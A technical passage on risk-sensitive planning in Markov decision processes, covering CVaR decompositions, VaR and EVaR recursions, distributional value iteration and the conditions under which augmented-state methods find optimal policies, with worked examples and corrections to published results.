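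Godbout and Durand turn this conflict into a general condition. The gap is zero exactly when some worst-case reweighting of whole runs is compatible with a tail mass for every partial history, subject to three requirements:

1. The tail mass starts at $\alpha$ and ends at $\alpha$ times the run's total factor.
2. At each step, the average tail mass over the possible next states equals the current one.
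3. The action that the policy prescribes at each assigned tail mass is the one that the plan takes there.

Only the third requirement can conflict with the others. If a policy does not depend on the tail mass, this requirement has no effect and the gap is always zero, which agrees with the decomposition of Pflug and Pichler.

When the gap is positive, the recursion overstates a policy's CVaR, so an algorithm that maximises the recursion's value can choose that policy over one with a higher true CVaR. Here, it rejects the policy that always takes $a_3$, which has a true CVaR of 50, for a policy with a lower true CVaR that the recursion values at 100.

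### No single policy for all risk levels

Godbout and Durand prove that some Markov decision processes have no single policy that is optimal for every initial risk level, so changing the algorithm cannot produce one. Their proof uses the same example, where the best action in state 1 is $a_2$ for initial tail masses below 0.375, $a_3$ from there to 0.6875, and $a_1$ above that. The first three columns of the table show the conflict.

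| Initial tail mass | Best action in state 1 | Tail mass in state 1 under that action | Best starting target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $a_2$ | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | $a_3$ | 0.5 | 200 |
| 0.75 | $a_1$ | 0.5 | 600 |

In all three cases the agent arrives in state 1 with a tail mass of 0.5, but it needs a different action each time. The current state and tail mass are not enough to tell the cases apart.

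Godbout and Durand conclude that one should train a separate policy for each risk level of interest, and they say the threshold method does this. But the threshold method uses the same rule for every risk level and changes only the starting target. For the targets in the last column, the rule in state 1 is to take $a_2$ if the target is below 100, $a_3$ if it is between 100 and 400, and $a_1$ if it is higher. This gives the best action in all three rows.

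### What the recursion does compute

Feinberg and Ding (2026), whose 2022 and 2023 papers Hau and colleagues had listed among those with refuted claims, accept the correction in *Dynamically Augmented CVaR for MDPs*. They now describe the recursion's value as a lower bound on the minimal static CVaR of the costs, and they attribute the gap to what each player knows. In the 2015 game, the agent can see the current tail mass and respond to it. If the agent must play without this information, the lowest cost it can guarantee is exactly the minimal static CVaR. For some plans, the opponent can reach the true CVaR only by anticipating what the agent will do later.

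Feinberg and Ding also propose keeping the recursion and changing the criterion. Their dynamically augmented CVaR is the highest expected cost that the opponent can inflict using only strategies that are optimal in the game. The recursion computes the lowest value of this criterion, and they give an algorithm for finding a policy that attains it. The agent doesn't observe the tail mass, so the algorithm computes it from what has happened so far in the run. Like nested CVaR, the criterion applies a CVaR at every step, but its tail mass changes with past gains and losses instead of staying fixed.

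*Dynamically Augmented CVaR for MDPs and Uncertainty Quantifications for Robust MDPs* calls this criterion "more natural than static CVaR" because it is time-consistent. For an agent who cares about the worst share of runs, the criterion has the same drawback as the nested one. In the second example, with the signs adapted to rewards, it gives $a_1$ and $a_2$ a value of 100 and $a_3$ a value of 50, so it ranks the action with the best tail last. The recursion's value is still useful as a lower bound for costs, because a policy whose true CVaR is close to it must be close to optimal.

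The error also affects methods that use the recursion as a first stage. *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* relies on the claim that an equilibrium of the 2015 game gives the optimal CVaR, and then lowers the expected cost without raising the CVaR. The first stage can therefore produce a suboptimal policy. The tie-breaking rule in the second stage remains valid, because it does not raise the CVaR of the initial policy, whether or not that policy is optimal. An agent could take the initial policy from the threshold method instead.

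### Entropic value-at-risk

Hau and colleagues also examined the entropic value-at-risk (EVaR), a coherent measure that Amir Ahmadi-Javid introduced in 2012. For costs and tail mass $\alpha$ it is

$$\mathrm{EVaR}(X) = \inf_{\lambda > 0} \frac{1}{\lambda} \log \frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda X}]}{\alpha}.$$

In its dual form, the relative entropy between the opponent's new probabilities and the original ones, a measure of how far apart they are, may be at most $\log(1/\alpha)$. There is no cap on single factors.

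In 2022 Xinyi Ni and Lifeng Lai proposed a decomposition of EVaR that multiplies the tail mass by $b(x')$, as for CVaR. Hau and colleagues show that it is wrong even for a fixed policy. In terms of costs, their example has a cost of 0 or 1 with equal probability, a tail mass of 0.75, and no later costs. The EVaR is about 0.86. Because a tail mass cannot exceed 1, the formula also limits every factor $b(x')$ to $1/0.75$. This is the cap that defines CVaR, so the formula gives the CVaR, which is 0.67.

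They derive a correct decomposition in which the opponent divides its entropy budget between the coming step and the branches that follow. If $q(x')$ are the new probabilities and $\alpha'(x')$ the tail masses in the branches, the condition is

$$\sum_{x'} q(x') \Big[ \log\frac{q(x')}{p(x')} + \log\frac{1}{\alpha'(x')} \Big] \le \log\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

This evaluates a fixed policy correctly, but it fails for optimisation for the same reason as with CVaR. The first formula avoids the problem because it is a minimum over $\lambda$, which can be exchanged with the minimum over policies. This leaves an exponential utility problem for each $\lambda$, and solving that problem requires no record of past costs.

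### A correct recursion for value-at-risk

The risk level does work as a state variable for VaR. The VaR with tail mass $\alpha$ is the smallest budget $z$ that the cost exceeds with probability at most $\alpha$. This probability is the average of the corresponding probabilities in the branches. So a budget $z$ is large enough exactly when we can give each branch $x'$ an allowance $\alpha'(x')$ such that the cost exceeds $z$ in that branch with probability at most $\alpha'(x')$, and the allowances average at most $\alpha$. Because the same budget must be sufficient in every branch, the VaR is the largest of the branch VaRs when we choose the allowances to make that largest value as small as possible.

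The agent wants the lowest VaR, and the division of the allowance is also a minimisation, so the two can change places. Each state also has its own action, so the agent can choose the best one in every branch separately. This gives the recursion

$$V_{n+1}(x,\alpha) = \min_{a \in D(x)}\ \min_{\alpha'}\ \max_{x'} \big[\, c(x,a,x') + \beta V_n\big(x', \alpha'(x')\big) \,\big]$$

with $\sum_{x'} p(x' \mid x,a)\, \alpha'(x') \le \alpha$ and all allowances between 0 and 1. A branch with an allowance of 1 can be ignored, since every run through it may exceed the budget. Hau and colleagues prove the one-step version for rewards and extend it to longer horizons.

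In the two-step example at $\tau = 0.9$, the two allowances may add up to 0.2. The risky action exceeds a remaining cost of 0 with probability 0.2, so the agent gives the whole allowance to the branch with a first cost of 4 and takes the risky action there. After a first cost of 0, it takes the safe action. The branch values are 4 and 2, so the lowest VaR is 4. At $\tau = 0.95$, the allowances may add up to only 0.1, which is too little for the risky action in either branch, and the lowest VaR is 6. The search over budgets in the target-level problem gives the same two VaRs.

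Under this recursion, the agent decides how much risk to allow in each branch, so it always knows its current risk level. With CVaR, the opponent sets the risk level, and the agent's plan can change the opponent's choice.

The recursion closely resembles one that Xiaocheng Li, Huaiyang Zhong and Margaret Brandeau published in 2022 for quantile MDPs, in which the agent maximises a quantile of the total reward. The two objectives can differ when the quantile is not unique. If the reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, every number from 0 to 1 is a median. Li and colleagues define the quantile as 0 in this case, while Hau and colleagues define VaR as 1. Hau and colleagues also correct the recursion for the lower quantile, where the average allowance must be strictly below $\alpha$ instead of at most $\alpha$.

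## Distributional value iteration on the original states

The recursions so far store a number for each state, or for each state together with a threshold or risk level. Distributional methods instead store the whole probability distribution of the remaining return. Matthew Sobel studied such distributions in 1982, and Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos popularized their use in reinforcement learning with a 2017 algorithm. Any static criterion can be computed from the distribution of the return, so storing this distribution for each original state is enough to evaluate a fixed policy without a record of past costs. But finding the best policy this way fails under almost every risk-averse criterion.

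### The distributional Bellman operator

Let $\eta(x)$ be a candidate distribution for the remaining return from state $x$. For a fixed stationary policy $\pi$, the distributional Bellman operator $\mathcal{T}^\pi$ turns the distributions of the next states into a distribution for the current one:

$$(\mathcal{T}^\pi \eta)(x) = \text{the distribution of } C + \beta\, G(X'),$$

where $C$ and $X'$ are the cost and next state under the action $\pi(x)$, and $G(x')$ is a random draw from $\eta(x')$. To compute it, the agent scales each next state's distribution by $\beta$, shifts it by the cost of the step and averages the results, weighted by their probabilities.

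In the two-step example under "always risky", the remaining cost at the second step is 0 with probability 0.8 and 8 with probability 0.2. The operator keeps this distribution unchanged for a first cost of 0 and shifts a copy by 4 for a first cost of 4. Averaging the two gives the correct distribution of the total cost, which is 0, 4, 8 or 12 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1.

Over an infinite horizon, convergence depends on how one measures the distance between distributions. The 1-Wasserstein distance is the average gap between their quantiles,

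$$W_1(\mu, \nu) = \int_0^1 \big|F_\mu^{-1}(u) - F_\nu^{-1}(u)\big|\, du,$$

where $F^{-1}_\mu(u)$ is the $u$-quantile of $\mu$. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, also give an equivalent form: the smallest possible value of $\mathbb{E}|Y - Z|$ when $Y$ has distribution $\mu$, $Z$ has distribution $\nu$, and the two may depend on each other in any way. The safe and risky actions, for example, have costs whose quantiles differ by 2 over 80% of the range and by 6 over the rest. Their distance is 2.8, although their means differ by only 0.4.

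The second form gives a short proof of convergence. Suppose two candidates $\eta$ and $\eta'$ are at most $d$ apart in every state. We apply the operator to both, using the same random cost and next state, and draw the two remaining returns jointly so that their expected gap is as small as possible. The costs cancel and the gap between the remaining returns is multiplied by $\beta$, so the new distributions are at most $\beta d$ apart. Repeated updating therefore converges to the policy's true return distribution from any starting guess with bounded means. Without discounting, the distance never grows but may not shrink.

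### Convergence when the agent also chooses actions

To minimise expected cost, the agent can compute a cost distribution for each action, pick the action with the lowest mean and store its distribution. The means then follow the ordinary Bellman equation and converge, but the distributions may not.

Suppose two actions both have a mean cost of 2. The first is a gamble that costs 10 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0, after which the run ends. The second costs 2 and leads to a state $y$, from which the system alternates forever between $y$ and another state $z$ at no cost. If value iteration starts from a guess of 1 for $y$ and −1 for $z$, the guess for $y$ after $n$ updates is $(-\beta)^n$. The sure cost therefore looks slightly worse than the gamble after one update and slightly better after the next. The mean of the stored distribution converges to 2, but the distribution itself keeps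 switching between a single value near 2 and the gamble, which are about 3.2 apart.

A tie-breaking rule wouldn't help here, because the estimates are never exactly equal. The jumps also show that the update with a choice of action is not a contraction, because a tiny change in its input can move its output by 3.2. In a finite model with a unique optimal policy, the agent eventually picks that policy at every update, and the distributions then converge.

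Convergence is not an issue over a finite horizon, but Marthe notes that several distributions can share the optimal mean. Which one the agent stores depends on how it breaks ties. The choice does not affect expected cost, but it can affect other criteria.

### Picking the action with the best CVaR

One shortcut is to keep the recursion but select actions by CVaR instead of the mean. According to Moghimi and Ku, Dabney and colleagues introduced risk measures into action selection in 2018, without a theory of the resulting policies. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) gives the rationale that an agent that can predict the full return distribution of each action can optimise its policy for a static criterion.

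In the two-step example at level 0.5, the safe action has the lower CVaR of the remaining cost, so the shortcut always picks it. This "always safe" policy has a total CVaR of 6, while the optimum is 5.6. The shortcut misses the optimum even though its stored distributions are exact. Those distributions describe only future costs, and the best action also depends on the cost already incurred.

The nested criterion gives the same policy here, but the two methods differ in general. The nested recursion replaces each distribution with a single number before going back another step. Suppose the safe action costs 5 instead of 2, and the risky action is now two coin tosses, costing 8 if both come up tails and 0 otherwise. The first cost is still 0 or 4.

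| Policy | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 9 | 9 |
| Always toss | 7 | 12 |
| Safe after 0, toss after 4 | 6.75 | 12 |
| Toss after 0, safe after 4 | 9 | 9 |

The remaining cost of tossing has a CVaR of 4, so the shortcut always tosses. This policy is optimal under neither criterion.

Lim and Malik showed in 2022 that the failure is general. Muni and colleagues list five papers from 2018 to 2024 that use this approach, and say the resulting policies optimise neither the static nor the nested criterion. Lim and Malik proposed a modified distributional operator, but Moghimi and Ku point out that their work focuses on problems where, unlike in the two-step example, some Markov policy on the original states is optimal for CVaR.

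### Only linear and exponential utilities work

*Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) shows that the shortcut almost never works for other risk measures. The result covers finite models with a finite horizon, no discounting and no added state variables. Working backward one step at a time, the recursion picks the action in each state whose return distribution is best under a fixed criterion, and stores that distribution. If this recursion finds the optimum in every such model, and the criterion is continuous in the 1-Wasserstein distance, then the criterion must rank distributions in the same way as the expectation or an exponential utility.

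The proof begins with two properties that the criterion must have:

- **Independence:** if one distribution is better than another, mixing each of them with the same third distribution, in the same proportions, must not reverse the ranking.
- **Translation:** adding the same fixed cost to both distributions must not reverse the ranking.

If independence fails, one can build a small problem in which chance leads either to a choice between the two distributions or to the third. The recursion picks the distribution that is better on its own, although the other is better when evaluated from the initial state. If translation fails, the same error occurs in a problem where the fixed cost comes before the choice.

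CVaR satisfies translation but not independence, because mixing two cost distributions with a third can reverse their ranking. In the original two-step example, after a first cost of 4, the total cost has a CVaR of 6 under the safe action and 7.2 under the risky one. Taking the safe action after a first cost of 0 gives a certain total cost of 2. When each of the two distributions is mixed in equal parts with this certain cost, the CVaRs are 6 for the safe action and 5.6 for the risky one.

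Every expected utility satisfies independence, but most do not satisfy translation. Marthe's example uses rewards and the criterion $\mathbb{E}[R^3]$. A gamble that gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/3 and −1 otherwise scores −1/3, so a certain reward of 0 is better. If the agent has already received 1, the gamble is better, because it scores 8/3 and the certain reward scores 1.

By the expected utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, a continuous criterion that satisfies independence ranks distributions by $\mathbb{E} f(R)$ for some function $f$. The translation property then determines the shape of $f$. Let $\varphi(h)$ be the certain cost that is as bad as an even chance of 0 or $h$. Adding $x$ to all these costs must leave the two equally bad, so

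$$\tfrac12 f(x) + \tfrac12 f(x+h) = f\big(x + \varphi(h)\big) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

Differentiating once with respect to $h$ and setting $h = 0$ gives $\varphi'(0) = \tfrac12$. Differentiating again gives

$$f''(x) = 4\varphi''(0)\, f'(x).$$

The ratio $f''/f'$ is therefore constant, so $f$ is linear if $\varphi''(0) = 0$ and exponential otherwise.

Kupper and Schachermayer's 2009 theorem identifies the same family, but it assumes that adding a known cost raises the risk by exactly that cost. Marthe and colleagues do not make this assumption, and their result holds even though the agent stores complete distributions.

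The continuity condition excludes the worst possible cost, even though this criterion has its own Bellman equation. The worst possible cost is not continuous in the 1-Wasserstein distance, because adding a huge cost with a tiny probability can raise it greatly while hardly changing the distribution. VaR isn't continuous either, but it also fails independence, so the recursion cannot optimise it in general.

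The recursion can still find the best policy for other criteria in some problems. In the two-step example, the CVaR shortcut is right for $\tau$ below 0.1 and above 0.6, where the optimal policy needs no memory. With discounting, the recursion fails even for exponential utility unless the risk parameter changes with time.

### What stored distributions are good for

Expected cost and exponential utility each have a recursion that stores one number per state, so storing distributions on the original states doesn't let the agent optimise any more criteria exactly. Ávila Pires and colleagues reach the same conclusion for methods that don't add a threshold to the state. Distributional recursions can optimise CVaR and other criteria when the state includes a threshold.

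Distributions are much more useful for evaluating a fixed policy, because the agent can compute CVaR or any other criterion from the result. Exact distributions can become very large, since the number of possible returns may grow exponentially with the horizon. A common approximation keeps $N$ equally likely values, chosen as quantiles. Marthe and colleagues prove that after $H$ steps the result is within

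$$\frac{H^2 \Delta}{2N}$$

of the true distribution in the 1-Wasserstein distance, where $\Delta$ is the range of a single reward. The error in the CVaR is at most $1/(1-\tau)$ times as large. For 70 rewards of 0 or 1 and $N = 1000$, the bound on the distance is 2.45, about twice the error they measured. For the mean of the worst 10%, the bound is 24.5, which is not much help when the return lies between 0 and 70.

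Distributional methods have also improved the average scores of deep reinforcement learning algorithms. The improvement seems to come from how neural networks learn rather than from better planning. Marthe cites a 2019 paper by Lyle and colleagues that found no such advantage for agents that use tables or linear functions.

### Approximating other criteria with exponential utilities

Even if exponential utilities are the only risk-averse criteria that the recursion can optimise, an agent can use their optimal policies as candidates for other criteria. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (Marthe, Bounan and colleagues, 2025) computes the optimal policies for all values of the risk parameter $\lambda$, a set it calls the optimality front. The agent then calculates the CVaR, VaR or target probability of each policy and keeps the best policy.

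The front contains finitely many policies, and the optimal policy changes only at isolated values of $\lambda$, because the exponential utilities of two policies either are equal for every $\lambda$ or cross only finitely many times.

The algorithm uses the gap between the best and second-best actions to find these values without checking a fine grid. At $\lambda = 0$ in the two-step example, the risky action is better by 0.4 and the costs range from 0 to 8. The bound guarantees that this action stays optimal up to $\lambda = 8 \cdot 0.4/8^2 = 0.05$, so the search can jump there. The actual switch is at about 0.070. Close to a switch, the guaranteed jumps become tiny, so the algorithm moves by a fixed minimum step instead and can miss a policy that is optimal only on a very short interval.

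The guarantee for CVaR comes from the entropic value-at-risk (EVaR), which for costs is never below the CVaR. Some policy on the complete front has the lowest EVaR, so the CVaR of the selected policy is at most this lowest EVaR. There is no bound on how far that CVaR lies above the lowest possible CVaR. For target probabilities, a grid of risk parameters can similarly get within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the best exponential upper bound on the probability of failure, but not necessarily within that factor of the lowest probability of failure.

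In the two-step example, the front consists of "always risky" and "always safe". At level 0.5, the method picks "always safe", with a CVaR of 6, no better than the shortcut. It can't find the policy with a CVaR of 5.6, because every policy on the front is Markov.

The main test models a shop that can stock up to ten items and places orders over ten periods with random demand. The front contains 20 policies. The table compares the best of them with other methods by the risk that profit falls below very low thresholds, which are set as fractions of the highest expected profit. "EVaR or exponential bound" refers to the policy that optimises the bound itself.

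| Method | Runs per million with at most 1/4 of the highest expected profit | Runs per million with at most 1/2 | Mean profit in the worst 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy on the front | 12.6 | 3,260 | 32.54 |
| EVaR or exponential bound | 23.3 | 3,280 | 32.28 |
| Highest expected profit | 111 | 5,730 | 31.45 |
| Nested criterion | 1,540 | 1,000,000 | 30.00 |
| Optimum with memory | 0.63 | 785 | not reported |

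The front does well compared with the other methods that use only the time and the current stock. At the lower threshold, its best policy fails about one-ninth as often as the risk-neutral policy, but 20 times as often as the optimal policy with memory. The comparison for the worst 5% of runs doesn't include the optimal policy with memory, so it doesn't show how much CVaR the agent loses by ignoring past profits.

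Memory matters less when rewards arrive only once. In a second test, a robot crosses a grid next to a cliff and gets its only reward when it falls or reaches the goal. Under the best policy on the front, the robot falls in 3.72% of runs, compared with 4.50% under the risk-neutral policy. Marthe and colleagues list 3.72% as the optimum, but they also list 3.38% for the policy that optimises the exponential bound, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

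In the shop problem, computing the front took up to 15 times fewer evaluations than a grid of the same accuracy, and in the cliff problem it took up to 100 times fewer. The algorithm stores return distributions as it runs, so it can evaluate many risk parameters with little computation. The same front then works for every criterion and risk level.

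## Conditions for distributional value iteration with an augmented state

Marthe and colleagues proved that storing return distributions on the original states does not let the agent optimise any new criteria. Adding a threshold to the state does let it optimise new criteria, but Bäuerle and Ott's method stores only a single number for each augmented state. In 2025, Ávila Pires and colleagues combined the two ideas by storing a distribution of the remaining return for every pair of original state and threshold, and worked out which criteria value iteration can then optimise.

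### The stock and the total

The 2025 theory uses rewards. Let $r = -C$ be the reward of the coming step, and let $G$ be the discounted sum of all rewards from now on. The threshold, which Ávila Pires and colleagues call the stock, moves from $s$ to

$$s' = \frac{s + r}{\beta},$$

which is the familiar update $(s - C)/\beta$. They write $\gamma$ for the discount factor and $\tau$ for the tail mass of CVaR. Here $\beta$ is still the discount factor and $\tau$ the level, so the tail mass is $1-\tau$.

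The criterion is a functional $K$ that gives every distribution with a finite mean a number, and higher is better. The agent applies $K$ to the distribution of $s + G$, the stock plus everything still to come. If $G'$ is the return from the next step on, then

$$s + r + \beta G' = \beta\,(s' + G').$$

The left side is the total as seen now, and the right side is $\beta$ times the total as seen one step later. The agent therefore compares the same total at every step, only on a different scale, and most of the theory follows from this identity.

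### Value iteration on pairs of state and stock

The agent starts from a guess that assigns a distribution to every pair $(x,s)$, such as a certain return of 0. One update does the following for each pair:

1. For each action, compute the distribution of $r + \beta G'$, where $G'$ is a draw from the distribution stored for the next pair $(X', s')$.
2. Add $s$ and apply $K$.
3. Store the distribution (without $s$) of the action with the highest value.

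If randomising can help under $K$, the third step also includes mixtures of actions. The greedy policy picks the best action for each pair.

When $K$ is the expected value of $\min(s+G, 0)$, the agent minimises its expected shortfall below a total of $-s$, or, in terms of costs, the expected excess over $s$. In the two-step example with a starting stock of 2, it ends up storing a return of −2, −4 or −12 with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The 2011 recursion stores only the expected excess of 1.8. The agent can also use the full distribution to compute the plan's CVaR, VaR or mean.

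Value iteration can safely start from a return of 0 here, although starting from a table of zeros made it fail with Bäuerle and Ott's operator. The agent adds the stock $s$ to the stored return outside the table, so a stored return of 0 has the value $\min(s,0)$, which is the negative of the terminal cost in the 2011 theory.

The distributions must depend on the stock. Lim and Malik's 2022 method used the stock to choose actions but stored only one distribution per original state. In the two-step example, it would store a single distribution for the second step, even though the optimal plan leads to a guaranteed reward of −2 at one stock and a gamble at the other.

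Let $V^*(x,s)$ be the highest value of $K(s+G)$ under any history-dependent policy, and let $V_n(x,s)$ be the value of the distribution stored after $n$ updates. Theorem 6 assumes that $K$ is indifferent to mixtures and to discounting, two conditions defined below. It guarantees that if the system is certain to reach a final state within $N$ steps, then $V_n = V^*$ for every pair $(x,s)$ once $n \ge N$, and the greedy policy is optimal.

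For an infinite horizon with $\beta < 1$, $K$ must also be Lipschitz with some constant $L$. Then

$$V^* - V_n \le L\beta^n D \quad\text{and}\quad V^* - V^{\pi_n} \le L\beta^n \Big( D + \frac{D_1}{1-\beta} \Big),$$

where $V^{\pi_n}$ is the true value of the greedy policy after $n$ updates. $D$ is the largest 1-Wasserstein distance between the first guess and the return distribution of any policy, and $D_1$ is the furthest that a single update can move the first guess. If costs lie between 0 and 10, $\beta = 0.9$ and the guess is 0, then $D$ is at most 100 and $D_1$ at most 10. For the expected shortfall $L = 1$, so the value is within 0.01 of the optimum after 88 updates, as in the 2011 theory, and the policy after 94.

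The theorem covers only the values. The stored distributions may keep switching between those of policies that are equally good or nearly so, as they can under expected cost. The theorem also assumes exact updates for every real number $s$, so rounding stocks to a grid adds further error.

Policy iteration works under the same conditions (Theorem 8). The agent computes the return distributions of its current policy, switches to the policy that is greedy with respect to those distributions, and repeats. The gap after $n$ rounds is at most $L\beta^n D$, where $D$ is now measured from the starting policy's distributions.

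That first policy must be stationary on the pairs. Suppose the problem has several levels and the agent starts from a plan whose $n$-th rule is good only at level $n$. Adding a step at the start of this plan shifts every rule to a level where it does badly, so even the best extra step may make the result worse.

In the two-step example, one round is enough. Starting from "always safe", the agent compares the two actions at every stock and switches to the risky action wherever the stock is below 0.5. The agent improves the policy for all stocks before choosing the starting stock. Moghimi and Ku's alternating search improves the policy for only one threshold function at a time, so it can get stuck at "always safe" when $\tau = 0.55$.

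### The three conditions

For the criterion $K$, the conditions are as follows.

1. Indifference to mixtures. Suppose one table of distributions is at least as good as another in every pair $(x,s)$. If chance then picks the pair, the first table's mixture must be at least as good as the second's.
2. Indifference to discounting (the paper's "indifference to $\gamma$"). If $K(Y) \ge K(Z)$, then $K(\beta Y) \ge K(\beta Z)$.
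3. Lipschitz continuity. If two distributions are a 1-Wasserstein distance $d$ apart, their values differ by at most $Ld$.

The first condition is close to the independence condition that the recursion on the original states requires. That recursion also requires the translation condition, which is unnecessary with a stock because the totals that the agent compares already include any fixed amount from the past. The stock therefore allows many more criteria than the linear and exponential ones. Without discounting, the second condition also imposes no restriction.

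The first two conditions make the update monotone (Lemma 14). Suppose that, for two tables $G$ and $G'$, $s + G(x,s)$ is at least as good as $s + G'(x,s)$ for every pair $(x,s)$. The agent follows some rule for one step and reaches a random next pair $(X', s')$. By indifference to mixtures, $s' + G(X', s')$ is at least as good as $s' + G'(X', s')$. By indifference to discounting, multiplying both by $\beta$ preserves this ordering. Since $\beta(s' + G(X',s'))$ is the total as seen before the step, $G$ is still at least as good as $G'$ after the update.

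Monotonicity then yields policy improvement. Suppose that, in every pair, using a rule $\pi$ for one step and then receiving the stored return is at least as good as receiving the stored return at once. Applying the update again preserves the comparison, so using $\pi$ for two steps is at least as good as using it for one, and so on. Over a finite horizon, this completes the argument, because the stored return no longer contributes after enough steps.

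Over an infinite horizon, the distributions after $n$ steps of $\pi$ converge to the true return distribution of $\pi$, but their values under $K$ might not converge to the value of that limit. Lipschitz continuity of $K$ ensures that they do. It also bounds the difference between the values of two distributions uniformly over all stocks $s$, although the values themselves are unbounded in $s$. The bound is uniform because adding the same stock to both distributions does not change the distance between them.

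### CVaR fails the first condition

CVaR is Lipschitz and scales with the discount factor, but it is not indifferent to mixtures. In the two-step example at level 0.5, the safe action has the better CVaR after either first cost, yet "safe after 0, risky after 4" has a better CVaR from the start than "always safe". Adding the stock to the state makes no difference, because the stock is a fixed amount that shifts the CVaR of both actions equally, so with CVaR as $K$ the agent always plays safe.

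The expected value of $\min(s+G,0)$ meets all three conditions. It is indifferent to mixtures because a comparison that holds in every branch still holds after averaging across the branches. It also doubles when the total $s+G$ doubles, and changes by at most as much as the total does.

### A scaling test for expected utilities

Lemma 12 does the checking for every criterion of the form $K = \mathbb{E} f$. Such a criterion is always indifferent to mixtures, by the tower property, and it is Lipschitz exactly when $f$ is. It is indifferent to discounting if there is a number $\alpha > 0$ with

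$$f(\beta x) = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha) f(0) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

The condition is also necessary. Subtract a constant so that $f(0) = 0$, and take two amounts $x$ and $y$ with $0 < f(x) \le f(y)$. Receiving $x$ for sure is then as good as a gamble that gives $y$ with probability $p = f(x)/f(y)$ and 0 otherwise. The two must remain equally good after discounting, so $f(\beta x) = p f(\beta y)$ and therefore $f(\beta x)/f(x) = f(\beta y)/f(y)$. The same argument works when $f(x)$ and $f(y)$ are both negative. If they have opposite signs, a gamble between $x$ and $y$ that is as good as 0 shows that the ratios are equal.

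The table applies the test to the main examples. The target is $-s$ for a starting stock of $s$.

| $f(x)$ | Aim | $\alpha$ | Lipschitz | Where Theorem 6 applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | highest mean | $\beta$ | yes | finite and infinite horizon |
| $\min(x,0)$ | lowest expected shortfall below the target | $\beta$ | yes | finite and infinite horizon |
| $-\lvert x\rvert$ | lowest expected distance from the target | $\beta$ | yes | finite and infinite horizon |
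| $-x^2$ | lowest expected squared distance | $\beta^2$ | no | finite horizon |
| 1 if $x > 0$, else 0 | highest probability of beating the target | 1 | no | finite horizon |
| 1 if $x > m$, else 0, with $m \ne 0$ | the same with a margin $m$ | none | no | finite horizon without discounting |

As printed, the lemma also requires $\alpha < 1$ whenever $\beta < 1$. Continuous functions that are not constant satisfy this requirement, but it would wrongly exclude the probability of beating the target, which meets the definition with $\alpha = 1$. Ávila Pires and colleagues treat that criterion as allowed.

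Exponential utility fails the test when there is discounting. The agent needs no record of past costs, but it must know how much time has passed, which it cannot infer from the stock alone. Bäuerle and Rieder can handle this utility and others that fail the test because they keep $\beta^n$ in the state.

### What goes wrong without the conditions

Proposition 13 shows that the first two conditions are necessary. If $K$ violates either one, there is a problem in which the agent stores an optimal return distribution for every pair, but a policy that is greedy with respect to those distributions is not optimal. For the condition on mixtures, the construction is similar to the two-step example. A pair is drawn at random, and the agent then chooses between two distributions whose ranking changes after mixing.

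With discounting, one idle step before the choice is enough to cause the problem. Suppose $\beta = 0.9$ and the agent wants a total above 1, expressed as the margin $m = 1$ with a starting stock of 0. After the idle step, it chooses between a certain reward of 1.05 and an even chance of 0 or 2. The certain reward looks better at that step because it exceeds the margin. Discounted to the start, however, it is worth only 0.945 and always fails, while the gamble succeeds half the time.

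The agent can avoid this mistake by putting the target into the stock instead of into $f$. With $m = 0$ and a starting stock of −1, the stock after the idle step is $-1/0.9 \approx -1.11$. The certain reward is no longer enough to bring the stock up to zero, so the agent correctly gambles.

A criterion that meets the first two conditions can still fail over an infinite horizon. In another example from Ávila Pires and colleagues, the agent can either end the run with a reward of 1 or wait, receive 0 and face the same choice again. It starts with a stock of 0 and maximises the probability that the total is positive. Ending the run immediately or after any finite number $n$ of steps is optimal, because the discounted reward $\beta^n$ is positive.

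Suppose the agent stores the return distribution of the optimal policy. Waiting one step and then ending the run also succeeds with probability 1, so waiting is a greedy action. If the agent breaks the tie by waiting, the greedy policy waits forever and the total is 0. The stored values equal 1 after every update, yet the policy never succeeds. Policy iteration can also fail, and every second policy it produces may be bad.

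The distributions for longer and longer waits do converge to a certain return of 0, but the probability of a positive total jumps from 1 to 0 in the limit. (The paper describes the tie as holding at every stock. With $\beta = 0.9$ and a stock of −0.95, however, only ending the run at once succeeds. The failure from a stock of 0 is unaffected.)

### With Lipschitz continuity, only expected utilities remain

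For the infinite horizon, the criteria the agent can optimise are largely limited to expected utilities, even though it stores whole distributions. By Theorem 21, if $K$ is indifferent to mixtures and Lipschitz, it is an expected utility with a Lipschitz function $f$.

The proof checks the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Any numerical criterion ranks all distributions consistently, and Lipschitz continuity implies the continuity axiom. Indifference to mixtures implies one half of the independence axiom, that mixing a third distribution into two others never reverses their ranking. The other half, that a ranking which holds for every such mixture also holds without the third distribution, follows from Lipschitz continuity by letting the third distribution's share go to 0.

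The theorem needs a small correction, because the arctangent of the mean meets both conditions but is not an expected utility. It ranks distributions exactly as the mean does, so the optimal policies are the same. The theorem is right if read as a claim about rankings.

Indifference to mixtures rules out some objectives, such as matching a given distribution. Suppose $K$ is minus the 1-Wasserstein distance to a fair coin toss between 0 and 1. Always getting 0 and always getting 1 are equally good, since both are at distance 0.5 from the coin toss, but an even mixture of the two matches it perfectly. This $K$ is Lipschitz but not indifferent to mixtures.

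Over a finite horizon, the criterion doesn't have to be Lipschitz continuous, and Proposition 22 gives an exception that is not an expected utility. This criterion is 1 if the total is certain not to be negative and 0 otherwise. It is indifferent to mixtures, because a mixture has no chance of a negative total exactly when none of its branches does. But it can't be an expected utility, because it treats a 1% and a 99% chance of a negative total as equally bad.

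In the two-step example, "always safe" scores 1 at a stock of 6, and every policy scores 0 at any lower stock. The lowest possible worst-case cost is therefore 6, the lowest stock at which some policy scores 1.

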